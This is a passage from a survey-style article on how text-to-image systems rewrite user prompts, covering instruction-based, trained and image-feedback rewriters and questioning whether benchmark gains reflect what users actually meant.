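Advertisers often want the same kind of double picture. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Concepts*, collected 1,500 visual metaphors from Pinterest and wrote prompts that name both sides of the comparison and the intended meaning. They then tested 11 generators, with a vision-language model answering questions about the pictures. GPT Image 1.5, the best of them, showed the right two things 93.6 percent of the time and conveyed the meaning 97.6 percent of the time. It combined the two in the right way in only 78.1 percent of cases and matched up their parts correctly in 76.5 percent. (If a light bulb stands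 for an idea, say, the glow should fall where the insight is.)

Generators had the most trouble with pictures that leave out one side of the comparison, so that the viewer has to infer it. Pictures that merge the two things or put them side by side were much easier. As in the simile test, generators had trouble leaving out something that the prompt named. A related system, *Beyond Pixels* (2026), takes its metaphor from an example image and applies it to a new subject, so the user can show the kind of comparison they want.

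VISTA-Guard's instructions make exceptions for visual puns and for prompts where both things being compared should appear. But a language model has to identify those cases from the prompt, and people who want different pictures can type the same words. Someone who types "my lawyer is a shark" may want a cartoon of a shark in a suit or a portrait of a fierce-looking lawyer.

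## How does a program rewrite a prompt from the words alone?

The simplest rewriter is an ordinary language model given the user's prompt and a page of written instructions. VISTA-Guard handles figures of speech this way, and many developers do the same for prompts of every kind. Other rewriters are first trained to copy good examples or to learn from another program's scores of the resulting pictures. Once in use, all of them rewrite the prompt without seeing a picture or hearing from the user again.

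### Written instructions

*Lens* (2026), Microsoft's report on a small open generator, includes the full instruction for its rewriter. The generator was trained on 800 million images with machine-written captions that average 109 words, so the rewriter has to turn a short request into text that resembles those captions. GPT-5.5 does this by default, but other language models can replace it.

The instruction has five rules. The rewriter must describe a single scene, without asking questions, offering alternatives or using words such as "maybe" and "or". It must keep every object, attribute, action and relationship that the user stated, and it may add details only if they fit the request and don't introduce important new objects. If there are several main subjects, it describes each one separately. It leaves a prompt that is already detailed unchanged or nearly unchanged. Finally, it makes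 simple inferences, so a blackboard with "the answer to 2+2" becomes a blackboard that shows 2+2=4.

Seven worked examples come after the rules. In one, the user types only "A family portrait." The table lists what the rewritten version contains and how much of it the prompt supports.

| Detail in the rewritten prompt | Support in "A family portrait" |
|---|---|
| Several people standing together | Implied |
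| A photograph | Likely, though a portrait can also be a painting |
| A gentle smile on the mother's face | A safe guess |
| A father, a mother, a teenage daughter and a young son | Invented, though the picture needs some number of people |
| A sunlit garden with hedges, in the afternoon | Invented, though the picture needs some setting |
| A navy shirt, a floral dress, a pale sweater, khaki shorts | Invented, though the people need some clothes |
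| A small bouquet in the son's hand | Invented, and the picture doesn't need it |

Most of the invented details fill gaps that the generator would have to fill anyway. Few users will mind the colour of a sweater, but nearly everyone who asks for a family portrait cares who is in the family. A single mother with one child gets a portrait that includes a husband and a second child. The rule against adding important new objects can't prevent this, because the rewriter can't find out what is important to her. Because it also can't ask questions or use the word "or", it must specify one family even when it has no information about the user's family. Without the rewriter, a new seed might have produced a family of a different size, but that is unlikely once the prompt specifies four people.

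The Microsoft team found this instruction through a search that involves no training. They gave GPT-5.5 the current version and written summaries of pictures that had gone wrong, asked for a better version, and repeated the process.

Rewriting raised Lens's score on GenEval from 0.843 to 0.930. GenEval has 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, and an object detector checks the resulting images. The gain depends on the language model that rewrites the prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest tested, the GenEval score fell from 0.843 to 0.820, and scores on two of the three other benchmarks also fell. A model about three times that size raised scores on all four.

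These gains don't show how well the general instruction works, because the team wrote separate instructions for the benchmarks. The one for GenEval gives the rewriter the benchmark's metadata, which lists the objects, counts, colours and positions that the picture must show. If the prompt and the metadata differ, the rewriter has to follow the metadata. Users don't supply such a list with their prompts. The instruction also suggests ways to pass the detector's check, such as arranging objects in a simple row with space between them.

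### Rewriters that learn from examples

A language model can write a plausible caption without special training, but its wording won't be adapted to how a particular generator responds. Training is meant to correct this. Promptist, an early attempt by Hao and colleagues (2022), used reinforcement learning to turn the small language model GPT-2 into a rewriter. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Google's Prompt Expansion (2023) was instead trained on pairs of short and detailed prompts, and it returned several expanded versions of each request. This is close to the "ambiguity in, diversity out" that Hutchinson and colleagues had proposed. The rewriters described below return only one version.

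Tencent's *PromptEnhancer* (2025) combines both kinds of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, needs short prompts paired with good rewrites. The team started with 3.26 million images and had a captioning model write short descriptions of them, which gave 2.26 million stand-ins for user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote several detailed versions of a prompt. Automatic checks for lost or altered meaning reduced a million examples to 611,921. Professional annotators then looked at pictures made from the competing versions and chose the best, which left 485,119 examples.

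Each example also contains a short chain of reasoning, which names the main elements of the prompt and spells out anything indirect. If the user asks for the national flower of China, for instance, the reasoning identifies it as the peony. Gemini wrote this reasoning after receiving both the short prompt and the finished rewrite. It had to explain how to get from one to the other without revealing the rewrite's contents. A language model with 7 billion parameters then learned to produce the reasoning and the rewrite from the short prompt alone.

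The annotators had to choose the version that best fitted the user's intent, but there were no users, because a program had written the prompts from existing images. The annotators could only judge what someone who typed those words would probably want. The examples also reflect some of the team's own defaults. For example, the team instructed Gemini to assume a photographic style when a prompt named no style, unless the content made that unsuitable.

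### A reward for specific mistakes

PromptEnhancer's second stage trains the rewriter on about 50,000 new prompts. The rewriter writes eight versions of each prompt, and Tencent's generator HunyuanImage 2.1, which stays unchanged, generates an image from each version. A separate model called AlignEvaluator scores how well each image matches the original prompt. A method called group relative policy optimisation then makes the rewriter more likely to produce the versions that scored above their group's average.

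The team trained AlignEvaluator on pictures scored on 24 points where generators often fail. These include negation (a bowl of noodles with no scallions), counting to three or more, working out what a pronoun refers to, and giving each of two people the right hair and clothes. They wanted a more specific signal than a general similarity score, which can stay high when a picture has five dogs instead of the four requested.

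In the notation of the earlier formal statement, where *g* is the rewriter and π the generator, this stage looks for the rewriter that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim g(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\left[R(x, y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, g_0)$$

Here *x* is the typed prompt, *x′* its rewritten version, *y* the picture and *R* AlignEvaluator's score. The last term is a small penalty (β = 0.001) for drifting away from *g*₀, the rewriter after the first stage. *R*(*x*, *y*) replaces *U*, the user's own satisfaction, in the formula for the best prompt. It depends only on the picture and the typed words, so a picture gets the same score for two people who typed the same prompt but wanted different pictures.

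On the team's own benchmark, rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 categories, stayed the same in two, and fell by 0.7 points for text layout and 0.9 for interaction without contact. The largest gain, 17.3 points, was for resemblances such as "a lake shaped like a guitar", which has the same form as the island shaped like a dragon. Accuracy rose by 17.2 points for impossible scenes, 15.0 for counting and 13.9 for pronouns.

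The benchmark covers the same 24 points as the reward, and the baseline is unrewritten prompts, so these results mainly show that the training achieved its aim. The paper describes PromptEnhancer as universal but tests it with only one generator. On the much harder GenOlympiad prompts, PromptEnhancer barely helped a different generator, perhaps because a small rewriter can't work out what those prompts require. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later presented *PromptEnhancer* at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and kept both training stages.

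### Learning from which picture wins

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, train their rewriter without example rewrites, because in early experiments supervised training made it explore less and overfit its training prompts. They considered scores for single pictures too noisy, so the rewriter learns from comparisons between pictures.

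For each prompt, the rewriter writes five versions, and a generator makes one picture from each. A vision-language model then compares every pair of pictures, in both orders, on several criteria. Each win adds a point to a picture's total, each loss subtracts one, and a tie changes nothing. With three criteria, the total can range from −24 to 24. The version with the highest total becomes the winner *x*_w and the one with the lowest becomes the loser *x*_l. The other three are not used.

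The rewriter then learns by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{g(x_w \mid x)}{g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{g(x_l \mid x)}{g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *g*(*x*_w | *x*) is the probability that the rewriter turns *x* into the winning version, and *g*_ref is the rewriter as it was at the start of the round. The function σ converts the difference into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does for two pictures' scores. Minimising the loss makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and β (set to 0.1) controls how close the rewriter stays to *g*_ref. Each round uses 10,000 prompts, and the best results came after six rounds.

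Four criteria can decide which picture wins:

- Image quality covers flaws such as malformed hands, crooked lines and impossible shadows.
- General alignment is a question-answering check, with questions drawn from the prompt, such as whether all four apples are on the table.
- Physical alignment concentrates on counts, positions, and whether each colour or size belongs to the right object.
- Aesthetics covers composition, richness of detail and artistic merit.

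Chen and colleagues trained a "general" rewriter on the first three criteria and an "aesthetics" rewriter on all four. None of them measures what a particular person wanted. Many of the training prompts came from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' prompts and their choices between pictures, but the training used only the prompts.

If one rewrite of "an app icon for hiking" adds a mountain and another adds a boot, both pictures match the words, so a judge that goes strictly by the words should score them equally on alignment. Image quality then decides the winner, along with aesthetics for the second rewriter. If the generator draws mountains better than boots, training will favour mountains, even if most people who type those words want a boot. Always guessing the most common intent would at least satisfy the largest group of users, but this objective doesn't specifically reward that.

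### What the preference-trained rewriter gained and lost

Chen and colleagues tested the rewriters on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts held out of training. GPT-4o, a different judge from the one used in training, compared each picture with one from DALL-E 3. The table gives the share of comparisons won by pictures from the generator FLUX.1-schnell.

| Prompt given to the generator | Image quality | Aesthetics | Match with the prompt |
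|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.469 | 0.314 | 0.419 |
| Rewritten by an untrained model | 0.431 | 0.263 | 0.417 |
| The same, with worked examples | 0.475 | 0.307 | 0.422 |
| Rewritten by the general rewriter | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.561 |
| Rewritten by the aesthetics rewriter | 0.495 | 0.818 | 0.424 |

The second and third rows test plain instructions better than Lens's scores do, because the prompts came from real users and had no list of answers attached. For this generator, rewriting without worked examples made the pictures look slightly worse, and rewriting with them made almost no difference. Whether written instructions help depends a good deal on the generator. With examples, the average over the three columns rose from 0.408 to 0.450 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.359 to 0.423 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but fell slightly for a fourth generator, JanusPro.

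After training, the general rewriter improved all three measures, and its pictures matched the prompt much more often. Rewarding aesthetics then cancelled that gain in matching, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and JanusPro the aesthetics rewriter's pictures matched the prompt less often than those from the original wording. In one example, the user asked for low light and got a bright picture. In another, the rewriter dropped the word "fat" from a request for a fat man.

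Removing any of the rewards lowered the measure it targets, which shows that they work as intended. Without the reward for image quality, quality fell to 0.364, well below the score of the unrewritten prompts. A rewriter trained only to match the words will apparently do so even when the pictures come out malformed.

In the published examples, even the general rewriter adds details that weren't in the prompt. It places "an anime girl in a kimono" among cherry blossoms in a Japanese garden. It adds ancient carvings and mystical symbols to a "stylized entrance to a rocky cave" and drops the word "stylized". Neither rewrite contradicts the request, so a judge that checks the picture against the prompt is unlikely to mark it down. But someone who wanted a cave in a simple, flat style would get an ornate fantasy scene. A longer prompt for an anime wizard began with "full body", and none of the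 six successive rewrites kept those words, though they describe her as standing.

The rewrites also got longer from round to round while win rates rose. That doesn't show that length helps, because both changed as training went on. After the sixth round, the pictures continued to match the prompts better, but their quality and appeal declined.

### One rewriter for many generators

Most of what a rewriter learns from one image generator seems to apply to others, perhaps because developers train generators on similar captions. Chen and colleagues trained a rewriter with each of four generators, then tested all four rewriters on two of the generators. FLUX.1-schnell scored 0.67 on GenEval with the original prompts, 0.75 with its own rewriter, and between 0.74 and 0.79 with the other three. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.70 with the original prompts, 0.76 with its own rewriter, and between 0.75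 and 0.78 with the others.

JanusPro was an exception. Rewriting lowered its GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.68 and its counting score from 0.59 to 0.38. Rewriting guided by worked examples, without training, lowered the scores just as much. Chen and colleagues suspect that JanusPro had overfitted to GenEval's phrasing. If so, its original score was partly due to familiarity with the test, which would explain why rewriting improved its results on two other benchmarks.

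Generators trained with reinforcement learning can memorise the phrasing of their training prompts and then fail on paraphrases. *PromptRL*, a 2026 system, addresses this by training the rewriter together with the generator, so the generator sees varied wording throughout. It reaches 0.97 on GenEval. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewriter and generator separate, as Tencent does, and teaches a small language model to reason before it rewrites. For FLUX.1-dev, RePrompt scored 0.76 on GenEval, compared with 0.70 for the original prompts and 0.79 for the preference-trained rewriter.

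The choice of language model also matters, and not only because of size. Among rewriters trained by the preference method for FLUX.1-schnell, one based on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an average win rate of 0.499, and one based on a Llama model with 70 billion had 0.510. One based on a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion had a rate of 0.409.

### Can rewriting be made safe?

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), from the developers of another open generator, makes the stronger claim that a well-designed rewriter should be "lower-bounded by the identity transformation", meaning it should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone. Such a rewriter returns a clear, specific prompt essentially unchanged and resolves the problems in a vague or contradictory one. On this view, the harm comes from rewriters that expand every prompt, whether or not it needs expanding.

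For a user with intent θ\*, the claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g(x))}\left[U_{\theta^*}(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[U_{\theta^*}(y)\right]$$

Both sides of the inequality depend on θ\*, which the rewriter doesn't know. If it knew both sides, it could guarantee the inequality by returning the original prompt whenever the left side was smaller. Instead, it has to decide from the words alone when to leave a prompt unchanged, and a prompt can seem clear and still have two meanings, like "a painting of a horse".

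Even a rewriter that recognises every vague prompt can't give every user the image they meant. In the invented hiking example, always adding a mountain satisfied more people than a 60-40 mix of mountains and boots. But if the generator produces that mix without rewriting, people who want a boot have a 40 percent chance of getting one, and rewriting cuts that chance to zero.

Returning a prompt "essentially unchanged" isn't quite safe either, because only an exact copy guarantees the original result. In the same report, adding "and" between the two animals in a Chinese-style blessing, "the dragon phoenix brings prosperity", changed the picture markedly, although the meaning stayed the same.

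The rewriter does help on average. It raised the Boogu base model's overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench, a broad recent benchmark, from 50.96 to 53.57 with Chinese prompts and from 51.00 to 53.73 with English ones. People who compared pictures without knowing which model had made them also rated the faster Boogu model clearly higher for text when it used the rewriter. To compare language models for the job, the team used an advantage score:

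$$S_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

A score above 1 means that rewriting won more often than it lost. With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the score would be 1.4, even though rewriting had made 30 of the 100 pictures worse. To test the claim, the team would need to report how often the rewriter leaves a prompt alone and how often its changes make the picture worse, but their discussion of the principle gives neither figure.

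Some of the report's other results go against the claim. With rewriting, the faster model's score on DPG-Bench, which tests long and detailed prompts, fell from 88.35 to 87.23. Its overall GenEval score stayed at 0.84, but its score for positions fell from 0.86 to 0.70 while its scores for counting, colours and attributes improved. The Boogu team has some reason to consider both benchmarks poor guides to what people prefer, and the one-point drop on DPG-Bench may be noise. The drop on positions is harder to dismiss, because GenEval's prompts are short and explicit, the kind that a rewriter should leave unchanged.

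The training methods described above don't teach a rewriter when to leave a prompt unchanged. PromptEnhancer compares eight rewrites, and Chen and colleagues compare five. Neither includes the original prompt among the candidates, so the top-ranked rewrite in every round of training can be worse than what the user typed. Adding the original would be an easy improvement, but the judge would still decide by the words and the look of the picture. In use, a service could generate pictures from both the original and the rewritten prompt and let the user choose. That would double the computation for image generation, but the rewriter would no longer have to detect when a prompt should be left alone.

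## Does it help to look at a first image before rewriting?

A rewriter that works from text alone can't identify which prompts the generator would have drawn correctly anyway. Generating an image from the original prompt first can show which ones need rewriting. A vision-language model, acting as a judge, compares the image with the prompt and lists what is missing or wrong. A language model then revises the prompt to fix those faults, and the generator makes a new image. Some systems stop there, and others repeat the loop until the judge finds no more faults.

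The first picture is evidence of how the generator responds to the prompt. If a prompt for a bear above a clock produces a bear behind a clock, the word "above" wasn't enough, and the revised prompt can describe the bear as standing on top of the clock. If the picture is already right, the prompt can stay as it is.

But the picture contains no new evidence about the user. The generator π makes the picture *y* from the prompt *x* and random noise, without access to the user's intent θ\*, so

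$$P(\theta^* \mid x, y) = P(\theta^* \mid x)$$

Seeing the generator's picture gives anyone who already has the prompt no further evidence of what the user meant. If Sarah's five-word prompt produces a mountain, that shows what the generator tends to draw for hiking icons. The picture could help reveal what she wanted only through her reaction to it.

### Training on pictures that went wrong

Drawing and checking an extra picture for every request takes time. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, avoid this by running the loop only to produce training data. Their system, FaithRewriter, starts with a text-only language model that expands a prompt. A generator draws the result, and a multimodal model decides whether the picture clearly contradicts the original prompt. If it does, the model assigns the failure to one of six types:

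- spatial logic and occlusion, such as an object that should be partly hidden but isn't
- attribute binding, such as a colour on the wrong object
- physical dynamics, such as an action without its visible effect
- counting and geometry
- negation and absence, when something appears that the prompt ruled out
- implicit concepts, such as a "house of cards" that comes out as a small wooden house

The model also identifies the part of the rewrite that caused the failure, then writes a revised prompt. The generator makes an image from the revised prompt, and a judge checks that the fault is gone, that everything in the original prompt is still there, and that there are no new faults.

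In one example, the original prompt describes a barbecue on a beach where a man "leans back slightly from a flare-up of flames". The first rewrite has him flipping burgers with a spatula and leaning back "exaggeratedly" from large orange flames. In the resulting picture, he holds the spatula in the air and a huge fireball bursts out of it. The revised prompt puts the spatula on the grill, has the man lean back only slightly, and says that the flames rise from the grill beneath it. The second picture shows a realistic fire in the right place. A careful editor could have caught "exaggeratedly" without a picture. It is much harder to notice that the first rewrite omits the source of the flames, because a reader assumes they come from the grill.

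A small language model then learns from these cases, first by learning to turn the original prompt into the revised one. Direct preference optimisation, which Chen and colleagues used on winning and losing rewrites, then trains it to favour the revised version over the failed rewrite. Both versions are long and detailed, so the model can't succeed just by writing more. Once trained, it rewrites prompts from the text alone.

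Liu and colleagues dropped every sample without a clear failure. Between 55 and 65 percent of the candidates had a clear failure, and 35 to 45 percent of all candidates also passed the final check, so roughly two in three revisions worked. The filter keeps vague stylistic edits out of the training data, but it also means that the small model, like PromptEnhancer, never learns when to leave the user's prompt unchanged.

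### How much the pictures added

To test FaithRewriter, Liu and colleagues wrote a benchmark with ten multiple-choice questions per prompt. Three vision-language models answered the questions from the pictures. The table shows their average score for rewriters based on one small language model, Hunyuan-7B, as the team added parts of the method.

| Training data for the rewriter | Average score |
|---|---|
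| None (original prompts) | 62.3 |
| Text-only rewrites | 67.2 |
| Text-only rewrites that a language model criticised and refined | 67.4 |
| Rewrites revised after seeing a picture | 70.1 |
| The same, keeping only those whose new picture passed the check | 72.4 |
| The same, with preference training | 74.1 |

Criticising the text without a picture added almost nothing, so the pictures seem to matter. In total, FaithRewriter scored 6.9 points higher than text-only training with this model, and 4.5 points higher with each of the two others tested. Its lead over PromptEnhancer, a text-only rewriter based on the same Hunyuan model, was only 2.2 points.

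The judges also rated directly how well each picture matched its prompt. Text-only training scored slightly worse than the original prompts with all three language models and all three judges, while FaithRewriter scored better than the original prompts every time. This is probably the study's best evidence that text-only rewriting adds details that make pictures match the prompt less well, and that checking pictures removes some of those details.

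FaithRewriter's gains over text-only training varied across public benchmarks. It scored 4.6 points higher on SpatialGenEval, which tests complex spatial prompts, and 12.5 points higher on that benchmark's questions about objects that hide one another. On GenEval, which uses short, simple prompts, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. FaithRewriter's prompts also raised three generators' scores by similar amounts over the original prompts (12.0 to 13.5 points on the team's own benchmark), so most of what the rewriter learned was not specific to one generator.

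In the user study, volunteers ranked four pictures for each of 60 prompts by how faithfully they matched the words. (The paper gives the number of volunteers as both 62 and 57.) They strongly preferred FaithRewriter's pictures, which had an average rank of 1.41, compared with 2.36 for text-only training, 2.68 for an untrained Llama rewriter and 3.55 for the original prompt. They also ranked the untrained rewriter's pictures above those from the original prompts, whereas the automatic judges scored them 4.4 points lower. The volunteers were told not to judge by looks alone, but looks may still have influenced them.

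Liu and colleagues present FaithRewriter as a remedy for short and ambiguous prompts, but they tested it on detailed prompts written by a language model. One describes a stack of six sticky notes three times the height of the two-note stack beside it. Such prompts leave little to guess, so the results show that FaithRewriter helps generators carry out explicit instructions, but not that it helps with a request like Sarah's.

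### Rewriting only what is missing

*VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs the loop for each request, without any training. A language model splits the prompt into small claims, and a question-answering check finds which are missing from the first picture. If the prompt asks for a boxer dog and the picture has no dog, the system skips the question about breed and counts the breed as missing too.

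The language model then writes a new prompt, adding detail only to the missing parts. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew a tilted tower for "The Leaning Tower of Pisa is standing straight", the language model added that the tower was upright, stable and no longer leaning. If every answer is yes, the prompt stays unchanged. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which uses a similar critic to produce training data, also keeps the prompt when the critic finds nothing to fix. VisualPrompter revises a prompt at most once, so it needs one extra picture.

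Across four generators and two benchmarks, VisualPrompter raised the average share of "yes" answers from 78.4 to 83.0 percent. Three older text-only rewriters all lowered it, with Promptist reducing it to 76.2 percent. Ten annotators compared VisualPrompter's pictures with those from the original prompts, and more than 60 percent of the time they preferred VisualPrompter's for matching the prompt. Its lead over Promptist was much narrower with FLUX.1-dev, the stronger of the two generators in that study, where annotators preferred VisualPrompter 43 percent of the time and Promptist 39 percent, with the rest ties.

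Some of the improvement comes simply from trying again. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, Wu and colleagues separated the effects:

| What the system does | No picture check | Only when the first picture has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original prompt | 72.1 | 73.8 (new picture, same words) |
| Has a language model rewrite the whole prompt | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Splits the prompt into claims and expands them | 71.9 | 77.0 |

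Retrying the same prompt when the first image had a fault gained 1.7 points, about a third of the full method's 4.9. General rewriting of only the faulty cases did slightly worse than retrying. It still scored 73.0, compared with 67.8 for rewriting every prompt, largely because it left good prompts alone. Without a first image, a rewriter can't tell which prompts to leave alone. But the system beat a simple retry only when it also used the image to decide which words to change.

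### Many pictures and a checklist

*RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses far more computation on each request. An analyzer model turns the prompt into a checklist of details such as subjects, counts, colours and positions. In each of the first two rounds, the generator makes four pictures from the original prompt with new seeds and four from a rewritten prompt. Each later round produces five pictures from a new rewrite and three edited versions of the best picture so far.

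A small scoring model chooses the best picture in each round, and a verifier then checks it against the checklist. Other programs help the verifier by describing the picture, drawing boxes around objects and estimating how far away they are. The process runs for two to four rounds, ending before the fourth if the analyzer finds that the major requirements are met or the verifier finds that all of them are.

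With FLUX.1-dev, this raised the GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.94, using an average of 18.6 pictures per prompt. Most of the gain came from the first round of eight pictures, which raised the score to 0.89. A second round raised it to 0.92. Chen and colleagues at ByteDance similarly found that, with structured prompts, extra rounds soon stopped helping once the main errors were gone.

Much of the gain is also available without rewriting. Choosing the best of 32 pictures from the original prompt raised the score to 0.85, two thirds of RAISE's improvement. Rewriting mattered most where the generator nearly always fails. For positions, the original prompt scored 0.21, the best of 32 pictures 0.52, and RAISE 0.83.

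### The cost of trying again

Garg, Singh and Nayak (2026), in *SIDiffAgent*, measure the time this approach takes. Their system expands the prompt, lists things to keep out of the picture, and generates an image. A judge then scores the image from 0 to 10 for looks and for its match with the prompt. If the average is below 8, an editing model tries to fix the image, up to twice. An image can pass despite a poor match, since one that scores 10 for looks needs only 6 for matching the prompt.

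The whole process took 2.31 minutes per prompt, compared with 0.78 for the plain generator on the same graphics card. Garg and colleagues argue that this saves users from regenerating or editing pictures themselves, which is plausible, but the plain generator could make almost three pictures in the same time for the user to choose from. The evidence on what people prefer is unclear because the paper reports that 50 participants preferred SIDiffAgent to a similar system in 69 percent of cases, yet lists the absence of a human evaluation among its limitations.

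| System | Pictures per request, including edits | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| FaithRewriter | 1 | No check during use |
| VisualPrompter | 1 or 2 | Nothing is missing, or after one revision |
| SIDiffAgent | 1 to 3 | Score of at least 8, or after two edits |
| RAISE | 16 to 32 | Main requirements met, or after four rounds |

SIDiffAgent also stores summaries of what worked and what failed for earlier prompts, to try to avoid repeating mistakes. On DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, this memory raised an automatic score of how well images match their prompts from 0.860 to 0.901, but the memory came from an earlier run on the same prompts. With a memory built from a different benchmark, the score reached only 0.8725, which better indicates how much the method would help with new requests.

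Training can replace some of this repeated work. Chen and colleagues found that a better-trained rewriter needed fewer corrections, and *PRISM* (2026) found that learning from visual feedback worked better than using it to revise prompts without training. A service with many users would therefore probably do better to generate the extra pictures once, during training, and save live checks for difficult prompts.

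More rounds can also make a picture worse. In some of SIDiffAgent's complex scenes, each correction improved one feature and damaged another. In other cases, the system added unusual details to the prompt that the user hadn't asked for and the generator couldn't draw. It then kept trying to correct the image to include them, which made the user wait longer.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

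The judge is a vision-language model that works from the same prompt as the rewriter. It can catch a mistake when it interprets the prompt more accurately than the generator does. One of Liu and colleagues' prompts describes an aquarium the size of a coffee table. The text-only rewrite led to an image containing an actual coffee table, a case of literalization, while FaithRewriter's rewrite did not.

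Looking at a first image doesn't correct a misreading of the prompt if the judge misreads it the same way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when a prompt is ambiguous, their judge sometimes approves pictures it should have rejected. Their published failures include a prompt that ends "corgi puppy, enamel pin", which most likely means a pin in the shape of a puppy. VisualPrompter rewrote it as a photorealistic puppy, outdoors, with a metal pin attached. That picture would pass every item on a checklist that only checked for a puppy and an enamel pin.

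A judge that accepts either reading of "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope" does no harm, because the picture passes whichever child has the telescope and the user's chance of getting the right one stays the same. The risk is greater when the system adds its own guesses to the checklist. RAISE's instructions tell the analyzer to infer unstated requirements from context and common sense, fill in ambiguous details, and assume a photorealistic style by default. If the analyzer adds a mountain to the checklist for Sarah's hiking icon, a picture of a boot fails, and the system will keep trying to replace it even if she wanted a boot.

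The checklist in the same instructions is meant to list the main subjects that must appear, preferably as nouns, so it could easily include the dragon from the island simile. Judges can also fault an image over details that nobody requested. In one of PRISM's examples, the judge rated a picture a strong match for a prompt about a fantasy castle in a forest, but still marked it down because it lacked glowing windows.

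Using a different judge to score the final pictures doesn't solve this problem. Wu and colleagues rescored their results with a second vision-language model and found gains at least as large, and Jiang and colleagues got GenEval scores between 0.92 and 0.94 with three different models running the loop. These checks make it unlikely that the gains come from one model misreading the images. But the judges and the people who ranked pictures in the user studies could compare the pictures only with the prompt, so all of these results measure prompt alignment.

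## Do higher benchmark scores mean that users got what they meant?

Developers usually support their claims for a rewriter with scores on public benchmarks, each with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed way of scoring the pictures. Most of these benchmarks use prompts written by a researcher or a program, not by a user who wanted a particular picture. How well a higher score reflects users' intent therefore depends on what the prompts contain and what the scoring checks.

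### What the common benchmarks contain

GenEval's short prompts follow templates. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) quotes "A photo of two bananas" as typical. The prompt doesn't specify ripeness or setting, and the detector doesn't check for them. Two green bananas on a white background get full marks, even if someone who typed the prompt was picturing a market stall.

DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts. An invented example in that style might describe a red bicycle against a blue wall, with a wicker basket on the handlebars and a grey cat asleep underneath. The scores cover the scene as a whole, the objects in it, their attributes and their relations. In both benchmarks, the prompt states nearly everything that counts towards the score, so a higher score shows better prompt alignment. A higher score can even mean a worse result for the user, as with the dragon that VISTA penalises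 and ordinary checks reward.

These two benchmarks no longer track general preference well either. GPT-Image-2 led the human votes that *Boogu-Image-0.1* cites, but it came 13th of 17 models on DPG-Bench in the same report. An experimental version of the Boogu model scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger version that the team released scored 0.85. The team blames artificial prompts, scores near the maximum, and test prompts leaked into training data.

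### Missing facts and missing wishes

A language model can use general knowledge to fill in some of what a prompt leaves out. For example, "traditional cuisine of the Mid-Autumn Festival" implies mooncakes. Other details depend on what the user wants, such as whether the mooncakes should appear in a photograph or an ink drawing, and the model can only guess these. The same detail can sometimes be either kind. A Christmas street scene implies winter to most people, but someone in Sydney may want summer.

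WISE tests missing facts with 1,000 prompts, of which 400 concern culture, 300 time and space, and 300 science. One asks for "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", and another for the pyramids of Giza at 8 pm Tokyo time, which is early afternoon in Egypt. GPT-4o sees each picture along with the prompt and an explanation of the right answer. It grades consistency with the prompt (*C*), realism (*R*) and aesthetic quality (*A*) from 0 to 2, which gives

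$$\text{WiScore} = \frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}$$

A beautiful, realistic picture of a trumpet would still score 0.3, so a WiScore of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the pictures are right.

Rewriting raised the WiScore of Qwen-Image from 0.62 to 0.88, and that of FLUX.1-dev from 0.50 to 0.73. But the rewriter was given an explanation of each prompt along with the prompt itself. In one of its worked examples, the prompt is for a famous flower that symbolises wealth in China, the explanation identifies the flower as the peony, and the rewritten prompt is "Peony." The gains therefore show how much a generator improves when the prompt contains the answer, but a deployed rewriter would have to supply that answer without an explanation.

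Language models often know the answers. When the generator BAGEL reasoned in writing before drawing, its score on the original prompts rose from 0.52 to 0.70. Giving it the rewritten prompts, which included the answers, raised the score only slightly further, to 0.73. Reasoning first also raised the score of *ThinkGen* (2025), from 0.55 to 0.76. Chen and colleagues report 0.83 for Qwen-Image with ordinary rewriting and 0.89 with their structured records. If Chen and colleagues' rewriters worked without the explanations, they did about as well as the rewriter that had them.

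*Z-Image* (2025) gives an example of such an inference. Given map coordinates, a rewriter without reasoning had the generator print the numbers on the picture. A rewriter with reasoning identified the coordinates as West Lake, in China, and prompted the generator for a picture of the lake. Most people would probably want the lake, though a few might want a poster of the coordinates.

Putting the answer in the prompt doesn't always help the generator draw it. Using a different judge, Niu and colleagues found that 60.1 percent of the difficult WISE prompts were still difficult after rewriting, including 43.2 percent of those about culture and 85.1 percent of those about physics. For instance, generators asked to show the early corrosion of galvanised steel tended to draw red rust instead of white deposits.

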